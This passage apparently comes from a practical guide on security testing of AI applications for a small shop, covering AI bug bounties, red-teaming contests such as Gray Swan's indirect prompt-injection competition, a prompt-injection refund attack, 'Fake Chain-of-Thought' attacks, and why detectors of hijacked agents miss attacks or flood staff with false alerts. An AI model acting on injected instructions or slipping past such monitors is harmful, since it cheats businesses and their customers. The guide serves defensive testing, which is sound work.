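Outsiders may find flaws that an organization's own threat hunters miss. A bug bounty pays people for reporting flaws in a particular product, and a public contest sets a challenge and pays the best performers.

Google runs one of the larger bounties for AI products. Its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* reports over 140 submissions on generative AI and more than $50,000 in rewards in the first year. About one in six submissions led to a product change, a rate similar to that of Google's other bounties. heise online's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025* puts the 2025 rewards for AI flaws at $890,000, including $400,000 for 70 valid reports at a single event in Tokyo.

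What people report depends on what the organiser will pay for. When Google opened a separate AI bounty programme in October 2025, it excluded prompt injections and jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek. Google said a bounty wasn't the right format for content problems, though it still wanted people to report them. That makes sense for a trick that gets a chatbot to write something rude, but the refund attack was also a prompt injection, and it cost the shop £740. A better rule for the shop would be to accept any technique that leads to a harm on its list.

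Sorting the reports has become the main burden for some programmes. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the widely used software project curl, said in Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that more than 15% of submissions used to identify real vulnerabilities, but from 2025 fewer than 5% did. At that rate, the team reads over 20 reports for each real flaw. Stenberg said each report now takes longer to check because some reporters paste his questions into an AI system and send back the answer. He ended curl's bug bounty in January 2026.

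TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* reports that Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source software on 1 October 2026. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid. The programme had received 192 reports the year before and rewarded 62 of them. The suspension did not cover Google's AI programme. Intel has also suspended a bounty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*, but hasn't confirmed that AI-generated reports were the reason.

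A paid bounty would probably bring a small shop more reports than its staff could read. The shop can still publish a security address, provide test accounts and ask reporters to describe the harm, the conditions, and how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. Someone who sends one screenshot may have tried the attack once or a thousand times. The shop should rerun each reported attack perhaps 20 times on its own copy of the application before starting a repair.

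Gray Swan relaunched its public contest platform, the Arena, on 20 October 2026 with a competition in indirect prompt injection called IPI Black. Kahn reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026) that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes, and that Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that participants attack production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools in real products. The models on the public Arena also have their safeguards switched on, unlike most of the models in Gray Swan's earlier competition, so the new results should be closer to what a customer would encounter.

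They still won't include the shop's refund rules. The shop benefits indirectly, when sponsors strengthen their models or the organisers publish a technique it can try. That benefit also depends on who takes part. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the first Arena's best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacks on agents take more technical skill, and he said fewer people are now both able and willing to attempt them. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates in response. Participants may use AI agents, but a person must direct each one, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves.

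Attacks submitted to contests also need sorting. In the earlier competition, Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates by comparing digital fingerprints, which match only when two texts are identical. A participant who resubmitted an attack with one word changed would therefore have added a second attack to the total.

### How continuous testing fails

A company can learn less each week from rerunning its saved tests, which may keep passing because the supplier has trained its model on those attacks. For example, OpenAI's newer models mostly resist attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, which Help Net Security calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought". A test set built around those attacks would now give mostly good results, whatever new methods attackers had developed since.

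The shop can detect whether its testers are repeating old techniques by calculating the share of findings that use a new one. If a spring exercise produces eight distinct findings and three use a technique the shop hadn't seen before, the share is 38%. If the autumn exercise produces six findings and none uses a new technique, the testers may be working through last year's list, and the shop should try different testers. Calling every rewording a new technique would inflate the share, so the person who classifies the findings shouldn't get credit for them. If an exercise produces no findings, the share can't be calculated, but the shop can check the testers against its deliberately weakened copy.

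Another failure is that nobody reads the alerts, usually because most are false. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found that, in 11 evaluations of detectors, attacks or other abnormal behaviour made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. The share is likely to be far smaller in a real application. In their own tests, one detector ranked hijacked sessions above harmless ones 88% of the time, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, it would have raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At ten minutes per alert, a supervisor would need over two hours to find each real attack.

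Abbasi and colleagues also trained detectors on one benchmark and tested them on AgentDojo, where none did better than chance. The ranking of the detectors changed when the agents used mostly unfamiliar tools. The shop should therefore test a detector on its own records before paying for it, and again after adding a tool. Two useful measures are the share of alerts that someone investigates within one working day and the number of alerts per confirmed case. The shop can also trigger an alert on purpose every month and time the response.

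Finally, findings can arrive faster than developers repair them. TechRadar reports that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its March 2026 monthly update, began using the AI model Mythos around April, and fixed 966 flaws in its September update. Few companies could increase their repair work that quickly. When the backlog is stable, the average number of open findings equals the number that arrive each month multiplied by the average repair time in months. If the shop's hunters report four findings a month and each repair takes three months, about 12 findings are open at any time.

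Time to repair is the obvious measure, but it can look better than it is in two ways. A median that covers only finished repairs leaves out difficult findings that nobody has touched, so the shop should also report the age of its oldest open finding. Stopping the clock when a developer closes the ticket counts repairs that may not work, so the clock should run until the repair passes a retest. TechRadar cites an experiment by the security company 1Password in which 49.3% of AI-written repairs left at least one way to exploit the flaw, and another 20.1% fixed it but changed how the application behaved. If repairs fall too far behind, the shop should pause the search for minor weaknesses and have the hunters help the developers.

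### What the law requires

For an ordinary company like the shop, the main legal duty to test comes from data protection law and isn't specific to AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 25 May 2018, and its UK counterpart require organisations to protect personal data with appropriate security. Where appropriate, this includes a process for regularly testing their security measures. The law doesn't specify how often or by what method to test, but a company that gave its assistant every customer's address and never tested it would have trouble defending the lack of testing.

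The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Developers of these systems must test them before release, and organisations that use them must monitor them and keep the logs they control for at least six months. An amending law in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. A shop's support assistant would not normally count as high-risk.

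The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires most financial companies to test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. Some companies, selected by regulators, must also run a test that imitates real attackers, normally every three years. An AI application that supports a critical or important function falls under the same rules as any other software.

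Official guidance on hunting goes further than the law. The UK's Cyber Assessment Framework, written mainly for operators of essential services, has a section on threat hunting in version 4.0, published in August 2025. Microsoft interprets the section's highest rating as typically requiring regular hunts with documented hypotheses, whose findings are turned into automatic detections. It also says this level requires features found in more expensive security products, such as its own. The shop's refund hunt met this description, as it had a written hypothesis, used six months of records and produced one new alert.
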